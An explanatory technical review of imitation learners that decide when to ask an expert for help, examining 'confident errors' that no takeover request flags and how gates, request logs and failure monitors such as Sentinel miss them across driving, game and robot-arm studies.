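# Confident errors that never trigger a takeover request in imitation learners that decide when to ask for help

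## How a learner decides to ask for help, and how an error gets past it

Imitation learning teaches a machine a task by example. An expert, who may be a person or a program, performs the task while a computer records what the expert observes and does. A training algorithm then fits a rule, called a policy, that the machine, or learner, uses to turn observations into actions. Researchers use this method for driving and for robot arms because steering a car round a bend, for example, is much easier than specifying what makes a steering angle correct.

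Some imitation learners act alone until a signal of their own uncertainty or risk crosses a threshold, then send a takeover request, and an expert takes the controls. The expert doesn't have to watch all day, but is alerted only to problems that push the signal past the threshold. If the learner is wrong while the signal stays low, it carries out the wrong action without requesting help.

### Why copying is not enough

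Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits the policy to a fixed set of demonstrations and collects no more. Its weakness is that the policy's own actions can lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. For example, an expert driver who keeps to the middle of the lane never shows what to do on the verge, so a policy that drifts there has no example to copy.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a run of T steps. This is because one early mistake can leave the policy in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run. For example, a policy that errs once in a thousand steps could average ten mistakes in a run of 100 steps, whereas multiplying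 its error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the computer records the situations it gets into, and the expert labels each one with the right action. The policy then trains again on all the old and new data, and the cycle repeats. With this method, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the expert's laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

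DAgger takes a lot of expert effort, though, because the expert must label every situation the learner visits. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the work exhausts a human driver, who also steers badly when the car does not respond to the wheel. Letting a person take over at will reduces the labeling, but the person then has to watch the whole time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, call this particularly impractical when a few people supervise many robots. The alternative is a learner-gated system (papers often say robot-gated), in which the learner decides when the expert steps in.

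### One time step

At each step, a learner-gated car receives a camera image, and its policy proposes a steering angle. A second piece of software, the gate, computes a number from the image, the proposed angle, or both, and compares it with a threshold. If the number is below the threshold, the car steers at that angle. If it is above, the gate issues a takeover request and the expert drives. The expert's actions go into the training set until the policy regains control.

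*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses one function to decide when to hand control to the human and another to decide whether the human should keep it. The first takes in the current state and the learner's proposed action, and the second also takes in the human's action. The system can therefore compare the learner's action with the human's only after it has asked for help. Before that, it has to use a substitute for the comparison, and the gates in the literature differ mainly in which substitute they use.

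### Four signals and what they assume

Write *o* for the observation, *a* for the learner's proposed action and *e* for the action the expert would take.

SafeDAgger, the method of Zhang and Cho, tries to predict the comparison itself. Its gate is a small network that estimates, without consulting the expert, whether

‖*a* − *e*‖² > τ

that is, whether the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance τ. They set τ at 0.0025, which marked roughly a fifth of the first training examples as unsafe. The assumption is that errors have a recognisable look, which a network can learn from past errors. Zhang and Cho argue that the gate has the easier job, since telling a crowded road from an empty one is simpler than steering, and that its separate training data make it sturdier in new situations. But the gate reads the learner's own internal features, so anything the learner's vision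 has thrown away is missing from the gate as well. The definition of error also has a hole in it. The policy controls both steering and braking, while the distance covers steering alone, so a learner that steered exactly like the expert and failed to brake would count as safe.

SafeDAgger's retraining adds a further difficulty, because after each round the expert labels only the states the gate flagged. Those labels, together with the original data, train the next version of the gate, so an error the gate misses never enters the data from which it could learn to catch such errors.

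EnsembleDAgger replaces prediction with disagreement. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train an ensemble, several networks on the same task, and have the expert act when the spread of their proposals is too wide:

Var(*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ) > χ

The published rule has a second condition, which directly compares the average proposal with the expert's action. That check needs an expert to compute an action whenever the variance is low, so a system running without one can rely only on the variance. The rationale for the variance rule is that experts keep their distance from danger, so a state unlike anything in the demonstrations is probably closer to failure. Menda and colleagues write that the variance rule, used alone, "allows an arbitrarily large perturbation in sufficiently familiar states", which fairly describes the failure at issue here. Networks trained on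 the same data can also share a mistake, in which case their variance is low.

ThriftyDAgger keeps the variance, under the name of novelty, and adds a second trigger for familiar places where a small slip ruins the task. Threading a ring over a peg is one of them. The gate fires if either condition holds:

Novelty(*o*) > δ or 1 − *Q*(*o*, *a*) > β

Here *Q* is a learned estimate of the chance that the learner will reach its goal from this point, discounted for delay. The method assumes that someone can write a test for the goal and that *Q* is accurate, which Hoque and colleagues expect only near the states it was trained on. The user sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps, and the method places each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values seen so far. The thresholds therefore depend on how often the human is willing to be interrupted, not on how many errors anyone would tolerate.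 A single signal with a 1% budget fires on about 100 steps in 10,000. If the learner errs on 200 of those 10,000 steps, even a perfect signal misses about half the errors.

Diff-DAgger applies to diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, take the finished action, add noise to it again, and measure how badly the network does at its own training exercise:

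*L*(*o*, *a*) = average of ‖*y* − *f*(*o*, √αₜ·*a* + √(1 − αₜ)·*n*, *t*)‖²

The average runs over random noise *n* and noise levels *t*; αₜ sets the mixture of action and noise, *f* is the network's output and *y* is its target. In most of the tasks tested, the gate fires when this loss exceeds the 99th percentile of the training losses on two steps in a row. The loss was chosen because ensembles can look uncertain when nothing is wrong. If a task has two good solutions, such as going round an obstacle to the left or to the right, the members may split between them. The denoising loss avoids this problem. It assumes that a bad action fits the training data badly, but a wrong action that the network learned from the demonstrations would fit well.

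*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) moves the gate outside the policy. A general-purpose model estimates task progress from the camera images, and the gate fires when progress drops sharply or stalls. This method doesn't rely on the learner's familiarity with the scene, but it does assume that a failure shows up as lost or stalled progress, and the gate can fire only after that has happened.

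### The four outcomes, and what a request log leaves out

At each step, the learner's action is either right or wrong, and the gate either requests help or doesn't. The table gives counts for a hypothetical learner that runs for 10,000 steps, errs on 200 of them and requests help 500 times.

| | Gate fires | Gate stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's action is wrong | detected error: 120 | **confident error: 80** | 200 |
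| Learner's action is right | false alarm: 380 | correct step alone: 9,420 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A confident error is a wrong action that the learner takes without asking for help because the gate's signal is below its threshold. The word "confident" describes only the signal, not an inner state. The detection rate is the share of errors on which the gate triggers a request, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps on which the gate triggers a request, here 380 of 9,800, or just under 4%.

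Cai and colleagues plot a case of each kind of mistake in a driving simulator. In one run, the car in front turns sharply right and the human judges a takeover necessary, but the ensemble's variance does not trigger a request. In another, the variance triggers a request on a curve that the learner is handling properly. These are two selected runs, so they show that both mistakes happen but not how often.

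Suppose an auditor has only the request log, which holds 500 entries. The expert acted each time, so the auditor can compare the expert's action with the learner's proposal and find that 120 of the proposals were wrong. The auditor can then calculate that 24% of the requests were warranted, but can't calculate the detection rate, which is 120 divided by the total number of errors, because the other 80 errors are among the 9,500 steps that left no entry. The same log could have come from a learner with no confident errors, whose detection rate would be 100%, or from one with 1,880, whose detection rate would be 6%. A longer log of the same kind would not help the auditor distinguish between these learners.

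A fall in expert interventions over time is also ambiguous. In Zhang and Cho's driving experiments, the share of time the expert drove fell from round to round, which could mean either that the learner had improved or that the gate had become worse at noticing errors. Zhang and Cho could tell the difference because they also counted completed laps and collisions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that fewer interventions may save money but withholding necessary help undermines safety.

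### Requests that come too late

A learner can fail by asking for help too late or by not asking at all. Lee and colleagues show both failures in a task where a robot arm plugs a charger into a socket. With Diff-DAgger's gate, the robot asked for help at 9.1 seconds, as the charger slipped. With ThriftyDAgger's gate, it kept trying to plug the charger in and asked at 14.7 seconds, after the charger had fallen. With the ensemble gate, it made no progress and did not ask for help before a 25-second time limit brought the expert in automatically.

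If each step is judged separately, the wrong actions before 14.7 seconds in the late case are also confident errors. But that case ends with a log entry, and anyone who investigates the entry can rewind the recording. Without the experimenters' time limit, the third robot's failure would have left nothing to investigate.

*TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of takeover as a key factor in how much a learner-gated system gains from its expert. Timing scores need careful reading, however. When a gate never fires on a failed run, Li and colleagues record the run's full length as the trigger time, so their average delay mixes late requests with absent ones. Their accuracy score penalises silent failures, but it averages the detection rate with the share of successful runs left undisturbed. Applied to steps instead of runs, the same formula would give the gate in the table a score of 78%,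 even though it misses two errors in five.

### How an outsider could find the 80

Studying the confident errors requires information that the gate has not filtered. An expert can provide it by watching even when the learner does not ask for help, but people miss errors too. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise simulated learners and found several occasions when the supervisor did not react in time, including some when the takeover came too late to prevent a crash. They also expect supervisors to relax as the learner improves, which is when the remaining errors are rarest. An expert could instead check a random sample of unflagged steps, but at the rate in the example, 500 such checks would find about four errors, compared with 120 in the 500 steps the gate flagged.

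Using a run's known outcome to detect missed errors takes less work. If the charger is on the floor and the log contains no takeover requests, the gate failed to flag an error. However, we can't tell from the outcome alone which step went wrong, and we miss any wrong action that luck or later correction made harmless.

In a simulator, the expert can be a program that gives its answer at every step, whether or not the learner flags that step. Zhang and Cho used a rule-based driver that had access to the true positions of all the cars. With such an expert, a researcher can fill in the whole table, and the resulting figures hold for the situations the simulator contains.

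The last route is a proof, which can show that confident errors must exist without finding one. Suppose two situations look identical to the learner but call for different actions. The learner takes the same action in both, so it is wrong in at least one. If that action is right in the other, a gate that depends only on the observation and the proposed action must either request help in both, which makes one request a false alarm, or request help in neither, which lets the error through.

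## Trials in which an expert was available and was not called

In an early study of learners that ask for help, *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) trained a simulated car that paused and asked a teacher for a demonstration whenever it was unsure what to do. They reported that the car still took some wrong actions with high confidence, typically because it over-generalised, extending a pattern in the teacher's examples to situations where the pattern didn't hold. They could study these errors because in some trials the teacher also watched the car when it had not asked for help, and could correct it.

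### The highway experiment

The car travels at a fixed 60 mph on a three-lane highway where other cars do 20 to 40 mph, so it has to change lanes or use the shoulder to avoid a crash. At each decision, a classifier takes as input the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in each of the three lanes, and outputs an action (straight, left or right) and a confidence score for it.

The gate requests a demonstration if the situation is too far from every earlier example or if the confidence score is too low. "Too far" means more than three times the average distance between an example and its nearest neighbour. The distance test is included because a classifier can be most confident in a region where it has no data. Low confidence tends to occur where the teacher did different things in similar situations.

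The program sets the confidence threshold by testing the classifier on examples held back from training and averaging the confidence scores of those it gets wrong. Mistakes that score above this average would not have led to a request. For example, if the classifier gets three examples wrong with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.67, and the third mistake is missed. Chernova and Veloso used the average so that noisy data would not distort the threshold, and they mention the maximum score as a more cautious choice.

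The study compared five ways of choosing demonstrations, all starting from the same 300 examples. Each policy then drove for 1,000 steps on a stretch of road not used in its training, and the measure was the number of steps in which it was touching another car.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| By the teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
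| By the learner, with one threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| By the learner, with several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| By the teacher, as corrections | 547 | 0% |
| By the learner's requests and the teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The teacher had no collisions on the same road. A car that always drove straight, hitting everything in the middle lane, would have been in collision for 30% of the steps.

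The two learners that relied on their own requests trained until they no longer made any. They were still in collision for 38 and 19 of the 1,000 test steps, usually because the car had merged too close to another and touched its bumper. A learner can therefore stop requesting help while it still makes mistakes, and someone reading only its request log could wrongly conclude that it had learned the task. The collision figures are not miss rates, because one bad merge can leave two cars touching for several steps and many bad merges end without contact.

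Whenever the learner acts without asking, the program saves the situation in which it chose the action. If the teacher sees that the action is wrong, she corrects it by entering the right one, and the program pairs her correction with the saved situation instead of the current one. It then retrains the classifier and recalculates the thresholds. For example, if the car has come too close to the one ahead, the teacher can show that it should have been changing lanes. An ordinary demonstration would start too late to teach this, because the learner makes the bad decision before the collision that shows it was wrong.

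Each correction therefore marks a confident error, at least in the teacher's judgement. In the run that combined both methods, 83% of all demonstrations came from the learner's requests, most of them in the first few minutes. But 73 of the last 100 demonstrations were corrections. As requests became rarer, most of the remaining mistakes were ones that did not trigger a request.

When a learner relies on correction alone, the teacher must pay full attention throughout. Chernova and Veloso slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could make accurate corrections. A learner that never asks must also make a mistake before anyone can correct it. With corrections alone, the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help. But the combined method used about 150 more demonstrations, which Chernova and Veloso attribute to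 requests in situations where the car would have acted correctly anyway. All these results come from a single teacher, who was one of the two researchers and so knew the system unusually well.

### A threshold taken from a driver's interventions

If a watching human can see errors that the gate misses, the human's interventions might show where the threshold should be. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, tried this with drivers who watched a learner and took the wheel whenever they judged that it had entered an unsafe situation. The learner was an ensemble of neural networks, and its "doubt" measured how far their outputs spread:

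doubt(*o*) = ‖diag(*C*)‖₂

*C* is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs for observation *o*. Its diagonal holds the variance of each output, here steering angle and speed, and the formula squares these variances, adds them and takes the square root.

The program logged the doubt each time the driver took over. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold at the mean of the last quarter of the log. They left out the earlier entries because those came from less trained versions of the policy, whose mistakes were less like the final policy's.

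Using the mean as the threshold has the same drawback here as in the highway experiment. Some of the interventions included in the mean will normally have happened when doubt was below it, and a gate using this threshold would not have requested help in those cases. But Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to judge how the finished policy would do in different situations, not to control the car, and proposed an automatic gate as future work.

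A simulation tested the threshold on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. The trained policy started from many positions, some with doubt below the threshold and some above, all drawn from the same moderate range of angles and speeds. From the low-doubt positions, the car collided about once every 1,650 metres. From the high-doubt positions, it collided about once every 130 metres, 12 times as often, and left the road 20 times as often.

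Doubt clearly helped predict danger in this setting. The remaining collisions from low-doubt positions may include confident errors, but the experiment can't show how many, because doubt was measured at the start of each run and could have risen before the crash.

Kelly and colleagues also compared maps of doubt with maps of the road, counting parked cars and everything off the road as dangerous. Over 40 random layouts, the threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. But in the layout they illustrate, even a somewhat higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe. The task was also simple, with seven measurements as input and obstacles that never moved.

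### A gate trained to predict interventions

Moving traffic is harder. In the driving trace described earlier, the car in front turned sharply and the supervisor judged a takeover necessary, but the ensemble's variance stayed below its threshold. Cai and colleagues use the trace to argue that variance is the wrong signal. The trace is weaker evidence than it looks, because they smoothed the curves over 20 steps, which would flatten a brief spike in variance. They also describe the supervisor as a human but report no experiments with people. In their training experiments, the expert was a neural network that already drove well.

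Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), trains a function to predict whether the expert would intervene. Call it *G*. A value near +1 means that an intervention is likely, and a value near −1 that it is unlikely. As before, *o* is the observation, *a* the learner's action and *e* the expert's. The first part of the training loss is

average of (*G*(*o*, *e*) + 1)² + average of *f* · (*G*(*o*, *a*) − 1)²

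where *f* is 1 if the squared distance between *a* and *e* exceeds a tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes *G* towards −1 for the expert's own action. The second pushes it towards +1 for the learner's action when the two differ. As the learner improves, *f* is 0 in more and more states, so *G* falls and the requests become rarer. A variance gate lacks this link to the expert's action. When the networks share a mistake in a familiar place, *G* still rises there if the expert has shown the right action.

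Both averages run only over states in which the expert acted. A second part of the loss covers the rest:

average of (*G*(*o*, *a*) − γ · max *G*(*o*′, *a*′))²

Here *o*′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the actions possible there, and γ is 0.99. Values therefore spread backwards in time. If the learner's swerve towards a traffic cone has a value of 1, training pushes the value of the step before it towards 0.99 and the step before that towards 0.98, so the gate can fire before the swerve.

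Cai and colleagues gave each learner-gated method 2,000 steps of expert help in a driving simulator, then tested the learners without help on new roads. The AIM learner completed 82% of its drives, close to the expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger's learner completed 60% and ThriftyDAgger's 58%. In a grid world where the learner has to pass through a series of doors, the rates were 63% for AIM, 38% for EnsembleDAgger and 42% for ThriftyDAgger.

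These success rates measure learning, and a learner can improve even if the gate misses errors. Cai and colleagues came closer to measuring missed errors. Their expert was a program, so its action was available at every step. They picked out the steps at which the expert braked hard or turned sharply, and counted how often the learner's action differed from the expert's. The AIM learner deviated less often than the two ensemble learners throughout training. However, the count doesn't separate the deviations that led to a request from those that didn't, so it gives no detection rate.

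It is doubtful that AIM can recognise errors in states that no expert ever labelled. If the learner takes a wrong turn at a junction and the expert has never acted at or near it, the first part of the loss contains nothing about that junction. The second part can give the wrong turn a high value only if the turn leads to states where the expert has corrected the learner. Otherwise, the value depends on how the network extrapolates from other states.

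When Cai and colleagues removed the second part, the success rate dropped from 82% to 57%. Spreading the values evidently helps the learner, but the comparison doesn't show how many errors in unlabelled states the gate catches.

The expert watches the first two runs in full. After that, the learner gets new labels only when it requests help, so an error that the gate misses stays unlabelled, as in SafeDAgger. The threshold is the 95th percentile of *G* over the states in which the learner has acted alone. ThriftyDAgger also uses a percentile as its threshold.

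### What demonstrations leave out

An expert can supply labels by performing the task or by watching the learner perform it, and the two methods reveal different errors. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) compared them. Its learners used reinforcement learning (trial and error to earn a numerical reward) instead of copying an expert, and they trained in a simulator that left out a feature of the real task. In one of the paper's examples, a car trained without emergency vehicles "will confidently keep driving" when it meets an ambulance, because the road looks the same to it with or without one.

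Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot as a situation, as the learner perceives it, that corresponds to at least one real situation in which the learner's action is unacceptable. One bad outcome is therefore enough to prove that a situation is a blind spot, but good outcomes can never rule it out, because the next vehicle that looks like an ordinary car to the learner might be an ambulance.

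Experiments in two simple video games tested a separate model that predicts a learner's blind spots and requests help where it expects one. In one game, a bird flies between pipes, and the learner trains in a version that rewards flying high. In the test version, some pipes are copper and flying high near them is dangerous, but the learner can't see what a pipe is made of. A program that can see the material either flies the bird itself or stops the learner when it does something unacceptable, and the separate model learns from this feedback.

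When the expert objected only to the worse mistakes, a learner that never asked scored −316 on average, and one that always asked scored 13. The model trained on corrections asked on 14% of steps and scored −125. After the expert had reviewed which of the learner's differing choices were acceptable, a model trained on demonstrations asked on 5% of steps and scored −373, which is worse than never asking.

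The cause was that the expert flew low near copper pipes from the start, so its demonstrations never showed the high positions the learner would reach. The learner's choices in the early, low positions passed review, so the model made no request as the bird began to climb. With a stricter expert, which objected to any action other than the best one, the gap between demonstrations and corrections almost closed.

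A gate trained only on an expert's own runs has few examples of the errors it's meant to catch, because a skilled expert avoids the situations where the learner goes wrong. The corrections did better because they came from the learner's runs, with someone watching.

The method also assumes, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues state, that blind spots coincide with something the learner can observe. For example, a car that can't recognise an ambulance may still detect an unusually large vehicle, and the model can learn to request help when it does.

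### The coin in the wrong place

In the bird game, the researchers removed the crucial feature themselves. A learner may also see everything it needs and still fail to use part of it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

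During training, the coin is always at the far right. In testing, it can be anywhere, and the learner runs past or jumps over it and carries on to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the learner has acquired a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does. The learner still runs and jumps well, so its movement doesn't look like a failure.

Trinh and colleagues trained the learner by reinforcement on the original levels. They trained the expert, a second program, on levels with the coin in random places. At each step, a gate either used the learner's action or requested the expert's for that step only. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other ending earned nothing. They ran each gate on 1,000 levels at many thresholds to compare gates that made the same number of requests.

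The first gates used five measures of the learner's confidence. Two were the probability of the action the learner rated highest and the raw score from which the network computes that probability. Two more were the probability and raw score of the action the learner took, which could differ from the highest-rated one because the learner picks actions at random according to their probabilities. The fifth was entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the actions.

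Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the values seen in training. A threshold that would have flagged 20% of the training steps, for example, flagged very close to 20% of the test steps. This suggests that moving the coin did not make the learner less confident overall, since lower confidence should have raised the share of flagged steps.

All five measures did better than no help, and none was significantly better than the others. Trinh and colleagues found that most requests came at the far right wall, where the coin used to be. The learner rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Its signal rose only after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended as usual, so the request came too late to prevent the confident error of passing the coin.

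Trinh and colleagues next tried gates that detect unusual observations. They trained an anomaly detector on the original levels, using either the raw image or the learner's internal features, which are the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. The detector using internal features clearly beat the confidence measures, while the one using raw images only just did, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Even with the better detector, they found no correlation between its requests for help and the appearance of the coin.

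### Random requests as a baseline

A gate that requested help at random, with the same probability at every step, significantly outperformed all five confidence measures and roughly matched the anomaly detectors.

Random requests are a natural baseline because they contain no information about errors, so any useful signal should easily beat them. A gate that fires at random on 5% of steps catches 5% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct steps. In the earlier example of a learner with 200 errors in 10,000 steps, 500 random requests would catch about 10 errors, compared with 120 for the learner's own gate.

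In CoinRun, the confidence measures did worse than random requests because their requests came at the wrong time. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert often acted before the learner reached the coin. At a random request rate of 10%, any ten consecutive steps have a 65% chance of including at least one request. A confidence gate with the same request rate makes many of its requests at the wall.

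To find out whether a better gate was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two gates on the test levels, with the expert present. One saw the raw image and the other saw only the learner's internal features. Training on the test levels would be cheating in a real application, but it shows how well a gate can do with each kind of input. Both gates did far better than all the others, and better than the expert playing alone.

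The image gate requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The gate that took the learner's features as input requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was and where the expert's jumps were useful.

From this, Trinh and colleagues suggest that the learner's internal features don't represent the coin at all. Training never required them to, because running right was always enough. If they are correct, no gate that uses only these features, or the action probabilities computed from them, can request help because of the coin.

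The evidence that the gate lacked information about the coin is indirect. A gate with that information would probably have used it, but training doesn't always find the best strategy, and asking for help near ledges already worked well. A more direct test would be to train a simple model to locate the coin from the features alone. Still, the explanation fits the other results, including the unchanged request rate and the anomaly detector's failure to respond to the coin.

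The CoinRun learner was also not an imitator. An imitator trained on the same levels could learn to ignore the coin too, because every demonstration would end at the far right. But it might not learn the same features, and Trinh and colleagues did not train an imitator.

### The same comparison in 19 environments

A result from one game may not hold in others. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across the 19 environments of a benchmark called YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"): three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, the learner trains on one version of the task and is tested on a changed version, such as one with a larger maze or objects of unfamiliar shapes.

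Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding at each step whether the expert should act. They scored each method by the reward earned minus a penalty for every step of expert control, and combined the results over a range of penalties. A method loses points both for missing errors and for asking needlessly, so a low score can show that a method is poor but not how many errors it missed.

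No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Requesting help at random, with a probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them, which Danesh and colleagues call surprising. The ranking of the other methods also changed from task to task. In CoinRun, the anomaly detector that used the learner's features had done better than the confidence measures, but the confidence measures significantly outperformed anomaly detection in 10 of the benchmark's environments.

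Danesh and colleagues checked whether badly chosen thresholds could explain the poor results. They normally set each method's threshold without access to the test conditions. When they instead set it using the method's true test performance, scores barely improved in most environments. Replacing the whole decision rule with one trained on the test tasks improved scores substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In those 10, adjusting the threshold would not have fixed the gate, because comparing one number with a threshold was too crude a rule.

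Danesh and colleagues also varied the inputs to the specially trained rules. In 15 of the 19 environments, rules given the raw observation did better than rules given only the learner's internal features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid worlds, where the observation is simple enough for the learner's features to retain most of it. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a learner trained only to do the task alone does not pick up uncertainty information that is useful and easy to extract.

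Training learners to judge when to ask for help may be useful. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), language-model agents rewarded for asking a human well-judged questions asked more necessary questions and fewer needless ones on new tasks.

In three environments, however, simple gates came close to the best achievable result. One was a grid world with a gap in a wall of lava. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the deadly edge cleanly separates high-confidence steps from low-confidence ones. Confidence can therefore be a good signal for some tasks, but the benchmark gives users no way to predict which ones before testing.

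It is unclear how far these results apply to imitation learners, because in 14 of the 19 environments the learner was trained by reinforcement learning, as in CoinRun and the bird game. The experts were also programs, which answered instantly, never tired and, in most environments, had been trained on the test tasks. Among the trials described here, only the highway experiment and HG-DAgger used human experts. Human experts would be slower and sometimes wrong, and a fixed penalty per step would understate the burden of interrupting them.

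The five robot-arm tasks come closest to the case at issue, because their learners trained on 100 demonstrations each. On every task, even the weakest rule trained with the expert present scored higher than the best simple gate, by about 14% on one task and by at least 20% on each of the others.

The 14% lead came from a task in which the arm packs pairs of objects into boxes. The best simple gate, a confidence measure, scored 0.73, while the specially trained rule scored 0.83 using only the learner's action probabilities. Those probabilities evidently contained information about when to call the expert, and comparing a single confidence score with a threshold did not extract it.

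## Robot trials scored by outcome, and incident records

When no expert is available to judge every action, researchers can judge a whole run of the policy, called a rollout, by how it ended. They record the learner attempting a task many times without help and label each rollout a success or a failure. They then feed the recordings to a monitor, a program that works like a gate but only raises a warning. A failed rollout with no warning is one in which the gate would not have asked for help.

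Nobody takes over during the recording, because a takeover would hide whether the learner would have failed. Recordings also let researchers test several monitors on the same failures.

Here, the rates count runs instead of steps. The detection rate is the share of failed runs with at least one warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs with at least one. This way of counting detections is generous because a warning in the last second of a run counts as much as one that leaves time to help.

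### Thresholds set on successful runs

Most of these monitors use thresholds set from successful runs alone, because failures are hard to collect and no collection covers every way a robot can fail. The usual method is conformal prediction, which turns past scores into a threshold with a known error rate.

Suppose the monitor gives each run a single score and researchers have recorded 50 successful runs. The score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, from lowest to highest. If the threshold is the 49th lowest of the 50 past scores, the new score exceeds it only by ranking 50th or 51st, which has a 2 in 51 chance, or about 4%.

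The argument works for any score, however poor. A monitor that gave each run a random number would also have a false alarm rate of about 4%, but it would miss about 96% of failures.

The argument doesn't cover failed runs because they don't come from the same distribution as the successful ones. Failed runs could all score above the threshold or all below it, and the scores of the 50 successful runs would be the same either way. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for its own monitor and states that the bound does not guarantee that failures will be detected. A guarantee about missed failures would require failed runs in the calibration data or assumptions about what failures look like.

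The bound on false alarms also no longer holds when conditions change. In one test, a robot had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and three monitors that scored how unusual the scene looked raised a warning on every successful run.

Agia and colleagues removed by hand any successful run in which the robot behaved unacceptably, for example by moving with a lot of jitter. If they had kept runs in which the robot closed a box but damaged its lids, the monitor might have treated later damage as normal.

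### Failures in which the robot sticks to a bad plan

Agia and colleagues built their monitor, Sentinel, around the distinction between erratic and consistent failures, which bears directly on confident errors. A policy that fails erratically keeps changing its plan, as when a robot switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. A policy that fails consistently keeps to one plan that doesn't accomplish the task, such as putting an object down in the wrong place.

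Sentinel's first component looks for erratic behaviour in policies that plan several actions at a time. In the box-closing task, the policy plans 16 actions, carries out four, and then plans 16 more. The last 12 actions of the old plan and the first 12 of the new one cover the same moments, so the monitor can compare them. Because the policy builds each plan from random noise, two single plans could differ by chance. The monitor therefore draws 32 plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the two batches. Its score is the running total:

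score = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ

Each *D* is the distance between one batch of plans and the next over the time steps they both cover. The running total of these distances never decreases, so a run that finishes below the threshold was below it throughout. A bound on the final score therefore covers the whole run.

The formula does not measure whether a plan is right. A robot that starts with a wrong plan and never revises it scores close to zero.

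The tests used diffusion policies trained on 15 to 200 demonstrations per task. In simulation, two robot arms had to close a box with three lids or lay a cloth over an object. Some changes to the box made the arms fail mostly erratically, by colliding with it, while other changes made them fail mostly in a consistent way. In the cloth task, the object lay outside the positions in the demonstrations, and the arms typically let go of the cloth before reaching the object. A real robot had to push a chair under a table.

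The table gives the share of failed runs on which each monitor raised a warning. The last row gives the false alarm rate of the two components together.

| | Box, mostly erratic failures | Cloth, consistent failures | Box, mostly consistent failures | Real chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plans at one moment | 26% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Consistency of plans over time | 99% | 12% | 65% | 80% |
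| Vision-language model | 77% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Consistency and vision-language model | 100% | 88% | 96% | 100% |
| False alarms of the combination | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

Agia and colleagues measured the distance between plans in three ways, which detected 93% to 99% of the failures in the erratic box tests. The consistency score detected only 44% of the failures in the two consistent sets combined. Judging from the percentages, there were about 34 failed runs in the cloth task and 52 in the box task, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

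Even 44% may overstate how often the consistency score catches failures that aren't erratic. Agia and colleagues sorted the tests by the kind of failure that each change mostly produced, without classifying every run, so some of the failures that the score caught in the second box test may have been erratic.

The signal in the top row of the table is the closest to ensemble disagreement, although the plans come from one network rather than several. In the cloth task, this signal stayed below its threshold on every failed run, so a gate that relied on it would never have asked for help as the robot repeatedly dropped the cloth short of the object.

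Sentinel's second component is a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input. Twice per run, Sentinel sends the model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and the model classifies the run as on course or failing. Adding the model raised the detection rate for consistent failures from 44% to 93% and the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

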